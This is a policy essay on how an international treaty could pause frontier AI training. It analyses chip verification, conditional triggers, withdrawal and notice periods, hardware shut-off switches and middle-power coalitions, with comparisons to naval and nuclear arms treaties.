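Whether checks are ready depends on what they must detect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities need different capacities as the risks change, including the ability to restrict training and sometimes inference (running a finished model). Inspectors who could spot large training runs might be ready for today's models but miss a dangerous one running on a few hidden chips. If governments wait until AI is dangerous before limiting it, checks that were once adequate can therefore become inadequate.

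Existing controls fall well short. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American limits on chip exports to China depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it travels through a third country, and stop a banned buyer from renting equivalent capacity or combining weaker chips. The limits provide none of these abilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that laws in the European Union, the United States and China rely on developers to report on their own systems, and that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

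AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into the leading AI companies, where they could walk around and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. They would use monitoring systems the companies already run, so governments wouldn't have to wait for new technology. Inspectors with that much access could probably check compliance with detailed rules, such as a ban on AI that does AI research by itself.

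This would make the checks ready much sooner for publicly known companies, but it would not find a secret project at a military site. It would also give each government's inspectors a close view of the other country's most valuable technology, and McBride and Thierer expect states to refuse that kind of access. With this approach, readiness depends less on engineering than on how much the two governments are willing to show each other.

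### MIRI's staged rollout

Appendix C of the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues describes a slow, staged move from present conditions to their full agreement, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The binding limits on training and research are part of the full agreement.

The checks in the report have a natural order, because monitoring every known data centre would give little assurance if a large share of the chips were somewhere else. Governments must first find the chips that already exist. To do this, intelligence services and police would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, so that none disappeared during the search. Inspectors could then monitor what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an old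 one.

The draft treaty in the same report doesn't follow this order. Its training ban would begin 120 days before the deadline for declaring chips. A country that feared cheating would therefore be safer joining at the end of a staged rollout than signing the draft without one.

But stages alone don't amount to a readiness trigger, because someone has to decide when to move from one to the next. If a fixed date decides it, the limit could start with half the chips still unaccounted for. If all members must agree, any of them can hold the process at the stage it prefers. A country behind in AI might be happy to stay at the transparency stage for years, learning about its rival's data centres while it went on training.

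### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would change the chips so that inspectors had less to check. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The two also summarised the plan with the economist Barry Eichengreen in a syndicated article, which Mint published in English and a Mexican newspaper published as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

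Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models quickly but can't practically train new ones. A manufacturer could even build an approved model's design and weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the chip. As the new chips arrived, governments would phase out the old ones. People could keep using AI, and the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

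The plan relies on the same concentrated supply chain as MIRI's drafts. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the company depends on one German firm for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also considers a complete halt in chip production feasible, because only a handful of sites make the chips and their main components, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

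In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater can catch up faster each year. Stopping chip production would ease this problem and leave fewer idle training chips for a sudden race when the pause ended.

#### How big a cheat would have to be

Training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, according to Fithian. Anyone cheating to go well beyond it would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to keep inspectors convinced that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That reassures Washington, but it gives Beijing more reason to worry about a secret American training run.

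The Astra run used 100,000 chips for five months, or about 500,000 chip-months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need around 42 years to repeat it. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, then five years later the same cluster could match Astra in about two months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow without new frontier training, and a cheat who matched Astra would only have caught up with a model that everyone could already use. Even so, a decade-long pause would need either much slower algorithmic progress or inspectors who could find far smaller clusters by the end.

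Inference offers another way around such limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model with modest training can reach frontier-level results by using more computing on each answer, for example by trying a problem many times or reasoning at length. Chips that run only approved models would prevent users from loading a new model, but not necessarily from getting better results out of an old one. Regulators would therefore have to judge a model by what it could do with a great deal of computing.

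#### What the hardwired pause waits for

This plan has two conditions. It covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, and it assumes that each wants to do so only if it can verify that the other has stopped. Holliday thinks China might join if the United States paused alone, but the ten-year version needs both countries. Danger isn't a formal condition, though he expects that a crippling cyberattack could quickly change what governments consider reasonable.

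The checks are not ready yet. Fithian says the tools for verifying that an existing chip isn't training a model will probably need some time to become reliable. The authors also concede in Mint that the pause might fail without a thorough enough census of the chips already in use. They expect that most chips can be found, because a company that spends millions on computers leaves records of the purchase and usually claims it against tax.

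Some parts of the plan can start before that census is complete. Inspectors could watch a few chip factories long before they had counted every chip in every data centre. A treaty could therefore stop the production of training chips first and ban frontier training later. The production ban would barely affect companies in the first months, when they could still train on the chips they had, and it would show whether both governments meant to continue.

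### All three conditions in one treaty

Suppose a treaty takes effect when the United States, China and twenty other states have ratified it. From then on, members must report large training runs, register their AI chips and admit inspectors. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP begins only when the inspectorate has registered 90 percent of the members' chips and the safety institutes have declared that dangerous AI is close.

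Thirty states have now joined, including the United States, China and Canada. The institutes have made no declaration, and the inspectors have registered half the chips. All three countries must report training runs, register chips and admit inspectors, but none of them has to stop training. A company in Toronto may begin a run ten times the cap as long as it reports it. France hasn't joined, so it doesn't even have to report.

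What happens next depends on whether the treaty requires both remaining conditions or only one of them.

| Situation | If the cap needs both conditions | If either condition is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No danger declared, half the chips registered | Members report but may train | Members report but may train |
| Danger declared, half the chips registered | Members report but may train | The cap binds all members |
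| No danger declared, 90% of chips registered | Members report but may train | The cap binds all members |
| Danger declared, 90% of chips registered | The cap binds all members | The cap binds all members |

The hardest case is when AI is declared dangerous while the checks are only half built. If the cap takes effect only when both conditions are met, the treaty lets members go on training models that their own institutes consider dangerous. If the declaration alone triggers the cap, the United States must stop training such models while half of the chips, perhaps including many of China's, are unmonitored, and China must take the same risk.

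A treaty could divide the response into two stages. A declaration of danger would immediately stop training at every registered site and the production of new training chips, both of which inspectors could already check. Members would then have a short deadline to register everything else. Hidden chips would still pose a risk, but for months rather than years, and members would have a much better idea of where to look for them.

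The readiness condition also gives members a way to stall. China or the United States could join, then register its chips slowly enough to keep the total below 90 percent. Each would therefore have a second veto after giving up its first by ratifying. A rule in the MIRI drafts would help. It requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't determine. If the treaty applied this rule to unregistered chips from a fixed date, a government that delayed the count would force its own data centres to shut down.

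## Leaving or suspending a limit when a rival breaks it

A joining trigger applies only when a limit first takes effect. If Canada's cap takes effect because the United States and China have both ratified the treaty, and China withdraws two years later, the cap still binds Canada. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership has fallen below the number that brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article 55 refers only to numbers, but no other rule in the Convention automatically ends a treaty when a particular member leaves. A government that will stop only while its rivals stop therefore also needs a way to leave the treaty or suspend the limit.

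### Four ways out

| Exit | When a state can use it | Notice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or termination for breach | Another member has violated an essential provision | At least three months, except in special urgency | The injured state or all the other members together, though the accused can object |
| Supreme-interests clause | Extraordinary events endanger the state's highest interests | Usually three to twelve months | The state that wants to leave |
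| Escalator clause | A country outside the limit builds beyond it | None in the 1930 naval treaty, three months in the 1936 one | The state that wants to exceed the limit |
| Automatic lapse | A date passes or a stated event occurs | None, unless a member's notice starts the clock | Nobody |

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets states end or suspend a treaty after a "material breach", which includes "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". A secret training run far above the cap would qualify, while a late report about a small run probably wouldn't. In a treaty between only the United States and China, either could end the treaty or suspend any part of it if the other committed such a breach. In a treaty with thirty members, every member except the violator would have to agree to end it. A single member could still suspend the cap for itself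 if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A cap on frontier AI probably meets that test, because one member's secret superintelligence project would threaten all the others.

The procedure is slow. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, the injured state must tell the other members what it plans to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If anyone objects, as the accused state surely would, the states must seek a settlement through negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and carries on as if nothing had happened may lose the right to act on it. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

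A supreme-interests clause lets a state leave a treaty without arguing over whether a rival broke it. Under the usual wording, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". No other member has to agree. Finke lists notice periods of three months in the Biological Weapons Convention, six in the 1991 strategic arms treaty START, and twelve in the nuclear prohibition treaty. The nuclear prohibition treaty also keeps a state bound until any armed conflict it is fighting has ended.

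A state can use the clause even if no one has cheated. In 2002 the United States used it to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from attacks by terrorists or rogue states. A government could leave an AI cap for a similar reason, such as wanting a stronger model to defend against cyberattacks.

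### Raising the limit or letting it lapse

Neither of these exits works well when an outsider overtakes the members. An outsider can't breach a treaty it never joined, and a member that withdraws to protect its supreme interests gives up the whole treaty. Finke suggests that members might rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. But Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone who signs an AI cap today can foresee that an outsider might catch up.

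Naval negotiators dealt with this problem by writing escalator clauses. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Article 21 let any of the three exceed its limits if it judged its security "materially affected by new construction" by a country that had not accepted them. It could tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and build it, and they could then make proportionate increases. The rest of the treaty stayed in force.

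The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) after Japan walked out of the talks. Japan had demanded an equal fleet limit instead of the existing ratio of three tons for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. Article 25 allowed a member to exceed the limits on ships and guns if a country outside the treaty ordered or built a ship beyond them. The member had to state exactly what it planned, and the three governments then had three months to agree on keeping the increase small. In 1938, Japan refused to confirm that its new battleships were within the 35,000-ton limit. The three governments had good reason to suspect that they weren't, and used the clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons without waiting for proof.

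Under an AI version, if France stayed outside a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴, members could train up to the same level while keeping the chip register and the inspectors. This is a more measured response than leaving the treaty, but it suits ships better than AI. A navy that builds a larger battleship than it needs wastes money, whereas if an AI cap rises with each outsider's latest model, one reckless country could raise it for every member past the point at which models become dangerous. Drafters could set a ceiling on the increases, but a member that reached it would again have to choose between falling behind and leaving.

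If a treaty lapses automatically when a member leaves, no one has to accuse a rival of breaking it. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice after a minimum term, without stating a reason. Japan gave that notice, and the preamble of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* cites the "forthcoming expiration" of both the 1922 and 1930 treaties as a reason for a new one. An AI treaty could use this idea to fix the problem with joining triggers. The cap would bind Canada only while the United States and China both remained members, and the depositary could tell at once if either had left. The clause wouldn't help against a member that stayed in and cheated.

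### Who judged the breach

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It had no end date, but a supreme-interests clause let either side leave on six months' notice. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave notice and immediately suspended its own obligations, then left the treaty in August. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

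No court or international inspector ruled on the American accusation. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and Washington relied on its own intelligence. The United States withdrew five years after making its accusation public, which would be far too slow if the violation were a training run lasting a few months.

In 2023, Russia unilaterally announced that it was suspending New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Finke reports that Russia accused the United States of failing to comply. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sharing data and allowing inspections but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States then withheld data of its own.

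A similar suspension would do more damage to an AI treaty. A country can still count many of its rival's missile silos by satellite after inspectors leave, but satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. If China suspended inspections and promised to respect the cap, the United States would have to rely on that promise.

New START expired in February 2026 without any ruling on who had broken it. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had already used. Because the expiry date was fixed, neither country had to prove a violation for the limits to end, but the limits ended for both regardless of whether either had complied.

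North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a legal judgement may achieve little. It gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though, according to Finke, many members don't recognise its withdrawal and some, including the United States, consider it in violation of the treaty.

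### How a state would leave the AI drafts

The withdrawal clause in Miotti's compute cap closely follows those in nuclear treaties. A member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must explain those events in its notice. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, after which the state still has its chips and can train models without the cap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts make leaving much harder. Article XV of the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the same supreme-interests wording and requires twelve months' notice, but no statement of reasons. During that year, the leaving state must help inspectors ensure that it can't build dangerous AI afterwards. It must give up its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or have them permanently disabled. If it pursues superintelligence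 after leaving, members can still take action against it, including military force as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues say that these measures go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one country that left to race on AI might prompt others to follow. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has almost the same article. Under that draft, before a member could buy chip-making equipment, the treaty's agency would also have to assess how likely that member was to leave.

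Article XV makes no exception for a state that leaves because its rival cheated. Suppose the United States discovers a secret Chinese training run and gives notice that it will withdraw. It must comply for another year and surrender its AI chips, while China might still have its hidden chips. Under the November draft, the surrendered chips must go somewhere the Executive Council approves. China sits on that council and can block a decision, so the United States might need China's consent to avoid destroying them. No American government would accept these terms, nor would a Chinese government in the same position.

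The drafters want members to respond to cheating by stopping the state that cheats. Article XI allows the council to order closer monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions, and Article XII allows members to sabotage or destroy the project. If, as the drafters believe, any superintelligence would kill everyone, a compliant state that resumed training would only add a second danger. But an air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war, so a threat to bomb China or the United States is less credible than a threat to resume training.

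A state could also argue that Article 60 still allows it to suspend the cap, since neither draft rules this out. Stating the right to suspend in the treaty would be safer.

### What a year's notice does to the faithful party

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, in line with the estimate by Scher and colleagues, when both countries stop. China then resumes in secret and closes the gap by one month every month. The United States gives notice on the day it finds out and keeps to the cap until the notice period ends. The table shows where China stands on the day the United States can train again.

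| When the United States finds out | 3 months' notice | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | China 3 months behind | Level | China 6 months ahead |
| After 2 months | China 1 month behind | China 2 months ahead | China 8 months ahead |
| After 6 months | China 3 months ahead | China 6 months ahead | China 12 months ahead |

To stay ahead, the United States needs a notice period shorter than its lead minus the time it takes to detect cheating. If the lead is six months and detection takes two, the notice period must be less than four months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, which would raise that limit to about five. Twelve months' notice is too long even if inspectors detect the cheating on the first day.

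A follower might catch up more slowly than this. In Gan's model, a country that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, so a year's notice would end just as it caught up. But a country that starts cheating two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months, so even six months' notice would end slightly after it caught up.

China fares worse if the United States is the one that cheats. The American lead starts at six months and grows throughout the detection and notice periods. If China detects the cheating after two months, the lead will be 11 months at the end of a three-month notice period, 14 months after a six-month one and 20 months after a twelve-month one. China could not recover its old position under any notice period, so it has even more reason than the United States to insist on a quick exit.

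A year's notice period does much less harm when a rival leaves openly than when it has already started breaking the cap in secret. If China announces its withdrawal, the United States can give notice the same day, so the cap stops binding both of them at about the same time. During that year, inspectors can check that China is still complying, and the other members can try to persuade it to stay.

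#### Where Finke's four months come from

Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house them. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond when it ended. A gigawatt site would take longer, with the fastest planned one needing 12 months. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

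The calculation works for an outsider that members can see building a data centre. A member that cheats in a finished data centre doesn't need to build first, and its rivals may not notice until the training run is well under way. Finke's figure would narrowly fail in the two-month case above, because China would be level with the United States on the day the United States could resume.

### Easy exit or hard exit

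Finke argues that governments should have a usable way to leave a treaty. Their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most other subjects, so they will prefer an agreement they can leave. If a treaty gives them too little freedom, they become more likely to violate it, especially where no one can switch off their chips. Unlike a secret violation, an open withdrawal at least gives the other members warning.

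The argument for joining a conditional limit also depends on how quickly a state can leave. In the earlier worked example, a state that complied while its rival cheated got 0, compared with 1 in an open race. A quick exit limits the time it spends at 0. A government that expected to be stuck at 0 for a year would need much more confidence in the inspectors before it signed.

Scher and colleagues have a good reason to want the opposite. A cap that any member can leave in three months may not last three years, let alone the decades they think necessary. Each government would also have to keep chips and research teams ready to race in case the others left. The vague supreme-interests wording makes this worse, because a leader could decide after an election or a recession that the national interest had changed.

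Finke would also do without a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. The default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would then apply. A member couldn't leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it, and even then it would have to give at least twelve months' notice. This would stop members from leaving on a whim, but it would be a poor default for two rivals that distrust each other. His recommended agreement instead has a five-year term, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it.

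A treaty could require a year's notice from a member that simply wants to leave, but allow a much faster suspension when a rival breaks the cap. A government in a hurry would then accuse its rival of cheating, as Russia accused the United States in 2023. If the accuser alone decides whether the cap was broken, any member can suspend quickly by inventing a violation, but if a council that includes the accused must agree, a state that did cheat can block the finding.

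Drafters could make the right to suspend depend on how the accused state responds. Both MIRI drafts already give it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If it then kept inspectors out of the suspected site for thirty days, the accuser could suspend the cap for itself. An innocent state could prevent this by letting them in. In the example with two months to detection, China would still be nearly three months behind when the United States resumed. This approach would fail if the accuser couldn't say which site to inspect, or if a cheating state could remove the evidence in time.

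### Shut-off switches and expiring licences

Hardware could take some of the pressure off the exit clause. Scher and colleagues describe three devices that governments could add to their draft, which itself relies on simpler deterrents:

- The United States and China could put mutual shut-off switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's.
- Factories could build locks into all new AI chips, which would run only while several countries kept renewing their licences.
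- Members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

With a shut-off switch, a state that kept to the treaty and caught its rival cheating in a known data centre could stop the run that day instead of racing, so a long notice period would matter much less. But the switch would work only on clusters that had one. A government with a secret cluster could switch off its rival's chips and keep running its own, so the switch might reward the kind of cheating it was meant to deter. Each country would also be giving its main rival the power to cripple hospitals, banks and companies that had come to depend on AI. A hacker or a false alarm could do the same permanent damage.

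Expiring licences are safer because members can reverse a mistake. If the United States suspected a breach, it could refuse to renew China's licences until inspectors had visited, then restore them if they found nothing. China could refuse to renew American licences in return, so neither could easily use the threat to win an unrelated argument. But only new chips would have the locks, so covering most of the world's hardware would take years. Until then, a member could leave and keep training on its old chips.

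Chips in a third country are harder to hide and easier to seize, but the United States and China would have to find a host that each trusted to resist pressure from the other. Neither is likely to send its military systems abroad. A host would be more useful for commercial data centres, whose owners could keep serving customers as long as their government stayed in the treaty.

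## Middle powers that restrain themselves first

A treaty that takes effect only once the United States and China join doesn't bind any other country until then either. Some writers want Canada, Germany, Japan and similar countries to restrain themselves first. Writers on AI often call such countries middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight but no frontier AI developer comparable to those in the United States or China. Scholars of international relations still dispute which states the term covers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

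### Acting at once or signing and waiting

Middle powers could agree on an act-first treaty, whose cap binds them as soon as enough of them join. They could instead agree on a waiting treaty, which they ratify now but which binds nobody until the United States and China ratify it too.

Suppose Canada, Germany, Japan and twenty other countries choose the act-first treaty and ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Their companies must stay below the cap while American and Chinese companies ignore it, and some researchers will probably move to California. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States and China hold about 82 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the cap would not apply to most of it even if every other country joined. But no holdout can stop the treaty from taking effect, and members get a working inspectorate and can use trade to put pressure on countries outside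 the treaty.

A treaty that takes effect only once the United States and China join requires almost no sacrifice from its members in the meantime, since a company in Toronto, for example, can go on training AI models. It would also make a pact between the two great powers more durable. Other developers might overtake them within a couple of years, but the ones most likely to do so would already have promised to stop. However, any penalties in the treaty would take effect only when its cap on training did, so Washington and Beijing would be under no new pressure to join.

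Waiting for rivals to join also protects Canada less than it protects the United States. In the earlier worked example, a great power that stopped alone got 0 because it let its rival win, but Canada has little chance of winning anyway. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that spending. If both great powers race, Canada ends up in much the same position whether or not it has capped training in Toronto. Canada does risk retaliation by acting first, and perhaps the loss of its access to American AI.

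### The Vassal's Wager

The most developed plan for an act-first treaty is a 2025 proposal by Alex Amadori and his co-authors for an agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. It rests on the same team's forecast, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that once AI does most of the work of AI research, whoever has the best AI will improve it fastest. The leader would then pull further ahead until it could overpower everyone else, a position they call a decisive strategic advantage.

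They expect a race between superpowers to end in one of three ways: one country wins that advantage, humans lose control of the technology and either die out or lose power for good, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war.

A middle power can neither win the AI race nor stop it alone. Some have nuclear weapons, but the team considers a nuclear threat against another country's AI research an unreliable deterrent, because the red line would be unclear and there would be no smaller step to take before catastrophe. That leaves the traditional choice of siding with a great power and hoping it wins, which the team calls the "Vassal's Wager".

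The wager succeeds only if the chosen ally finishes first, keeps control of what it builds and avoids a devastating war. Suppose Canada's government puts the chance of an American win at 70 percent, the chance that the winner keeps control at 80 percent, and the chance of avoiding war at 85 percent, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of all three is then about 48 percent. Even if all three conditions were met, Canada would have no recourse should a United States armed with superintelligence ignore its sovereignty.

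This makes the wager look bad, but it doesn't show that a coalition is a better one. A failed coalition would leave Canada roughly where it would have been anyway, but with an angry ally. The forecast also depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. The team admits that events are much harder to predict if progress levels off before that happens, though they think middle powers would still lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

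Others think a junior partner has more scope to act. Chatham House, the British think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", since Emirati investment strengthens the American position. Aligning with a superpower gives a country the best technology without the expense of developing it. The main drawback, according to Chatham House, is that a junior partner has limited room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

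Forethought, a research organisation, accepts much of the gloomy forecast but draws the opposite conclusion. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing as much as 99 percent of world output. It advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to use the supply of chips and chip-making equipment to bargain for a share of the results. A country can't use the same leverage to secure both a share and a ban, so governments would have to choose between the two plans fairly early.

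### What members of the coalition would owe

Amadori and his co-authors leave the training cap to a separate system of limits and checks, which members would also adopt. They suggest Articles IV to IX of the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which contain its limits on training, chips and research. Their own agreement deals with how a coalition could push others into that system when few have joined.

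Members would place comprehensive export controls on hardware and software useful for AI. They would also restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. If the United States stayed out, that could mean restricting the leading American chatbots and coding tools, which many businesses in member countries use. For most middle powers, these import restrictions would be a much bigger sacrifice than the training cap, because few of their companies can afford the training it would stop.

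The agreement would take effect once its signatories made up at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and at least 20 percent of its population. It therefore depends on other states joining, but requires only a coalition large enough to be worth joining, whether or not rivals are in it. Early signatories would show each other that they were willing to commit without provoking a great power while they were still weak.

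The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The table applies both requirements to the countries that first signed a September 2026 appeal on frontier AI (described below), using rough figures for 2025.

| Group | Share of world output | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that first signed the appeal | 15% | 6% | No |
| Those countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | No |
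| Those countries, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 27% | Yes |

Without India, the coalition would need about four countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. None of them has much reason to give up cheap American or Chinese AI just because Europeans are worried about superintelligence, so the coalition would have to offer them something. The requirement also doesn't cover chips, so a coalition could pass both tests without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, and would then have little to withhold.

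### Penalties that rise with the danger

The agreement would set a series of red lines for AI research, each with a penalty. A country that crossed one would first face stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the offender knew what to expect and couldn't retaliate against whichever member had acted first.

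Beyond sanctions, members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence against it. This raises the same legal problem as the MIRI drafts, but a worse practical one. Under those drafts, the United States and China would enforce the rule, whereas under this proposal Canada and Germany would be threatening a nuclear-armed country that could destroy them.

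Timing is another weakness. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that if American or Chinese leaders think superintelligence is two to five years away, they will absorb enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori called this reasonable and said it was the reason for the harsher measures. In darker scenarios, he hopes sanctions would slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence. The proposal also concedes that economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. The plan therefore works best if the coalition forms while leaders still think superintelligence is distant, but that is also when they are least willing to make sacrifices to stop it.

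### How the United States or China would come in

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China, and might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the governing council. Amadori and his co-authors start with middle powers. As more states join, membership becomes more attractive and staying out more harmful, until one superpower sees that it could badly damage the other by joining. The other would then face both the coalition and its main rival.

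This account doesn't fully explain why either superpower would join first. If China joined the coalition while the United States was still racing, it would have to stop its own frontier work, which is the outcome worth 0 in the worked example. China would accept that only if it was confident that the coalition's penalties, combined with China's own, would stop the Americans quickly. Otherwise each superpower would wait for the other.

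A joining trigger for the two great powers alone could close the gap. The cap would bind Canada and the other middle powers at once, while China could ratify on the condition that it be bound only when the United States ratified too. To keep some pressure on Washington, the coalition could lift part of its trade restrictions on China when China ratified. China would then benefit from ratifying even before the cap applied to it, though the coalition would be trading with a country that was still racing.

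### Pressing members one at a time

The same critic pointed out that even if members impose penalties together, Washington can still deal with each one separately. The United States could encourage early defection by offering one government a tariff cut and threatening another with the loss of military support, and China has its own ways to encourage defection.

In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Canada dropped the tax within days, although it had passed the law a year earlier and was about to collect the first payments. An import restriction on American AI would affect the same companies far more, and the United States buys most of what Canada exports.

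Amadori agreed that the objection was good and said the first version of the proposal did not address it for lack of time. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but he thinks the agreement ultimately needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A government with superficial motives could be easy to tempt into defecting, but it would be difficult to tempt one that believed even the best outcome of superintelligence would be the United States dismantling its country, in effect if not literally.

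The argument about conviction is plausible for a few governments, but less so for a coalition that needs countries with a fifth of the world's population. Elections also change governments, and a new one may not share the belief. Heavy penalties for leaving make joining more frightening, particularly for a small country that expects Washington to pressure it first. A shared fund to compensate members hit by retaliation would address the problem more directly. It would have to be very large to protect Canada, and richer members would need to pay into it before anyone knew who would be punished.

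### The machines and the mirrors

The case for taking middle powers seriously depends largely on their role in making chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and the German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors that focus it. No other firm can yet replace either company, so the Dutch and German governments could each halt the global supply of new machines.

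In principle this is a powerful lever, because AI hardware is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that quarterly chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If a country's stock were growing at that rate and all new supplies stopped, after one year it would have 40 percent of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16 percent.

Withholding chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect than withholding chips, because factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could keep producing with the machines they have, and designers could keep improving the chips. ASML could disrupt production sooner by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts these factories depend on. Even then, companies could keep training AI on the chips already in their data centres, and a government close to superintelligence might not need many more.

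An embargo on chipmaking machines would also affect the rival states unevenly. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. China still buys older machines and would be hurt by losing them, but it already has no access to the best ones. A new embargo would therefore fall mostly on the United States and its suppliers, and might help China catch up. American leaders would be unlikely to see this as neutral enforcement of a safety treaty.

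The United States also has leverage over ASML. The Dutch could block sales of the company's most advanced machines to the United States, but the United States could stop ASML from building them, because their light source is made in San Diego. The 2019 decision suggests that the United States usually gets its way. The Dutch might not yield again, though, since blocking sales to China harmed them much less than capping AI at home or defying an ally would.

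Amadori's team names Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay a superpower's programme by denying it supplies, but expects superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. An embargo would give them a strong reason to hurry. If that forecast is right, chip suppliers could give states more time to negotiate a treaty but couldn't sustain a halt for decades by themselves.

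### What governments have signed

No government has joined a coalition of this kind. The closest to a collective position is a statement that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The list includes the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, but nobody from the United States, China, India, Britain or France. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

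The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

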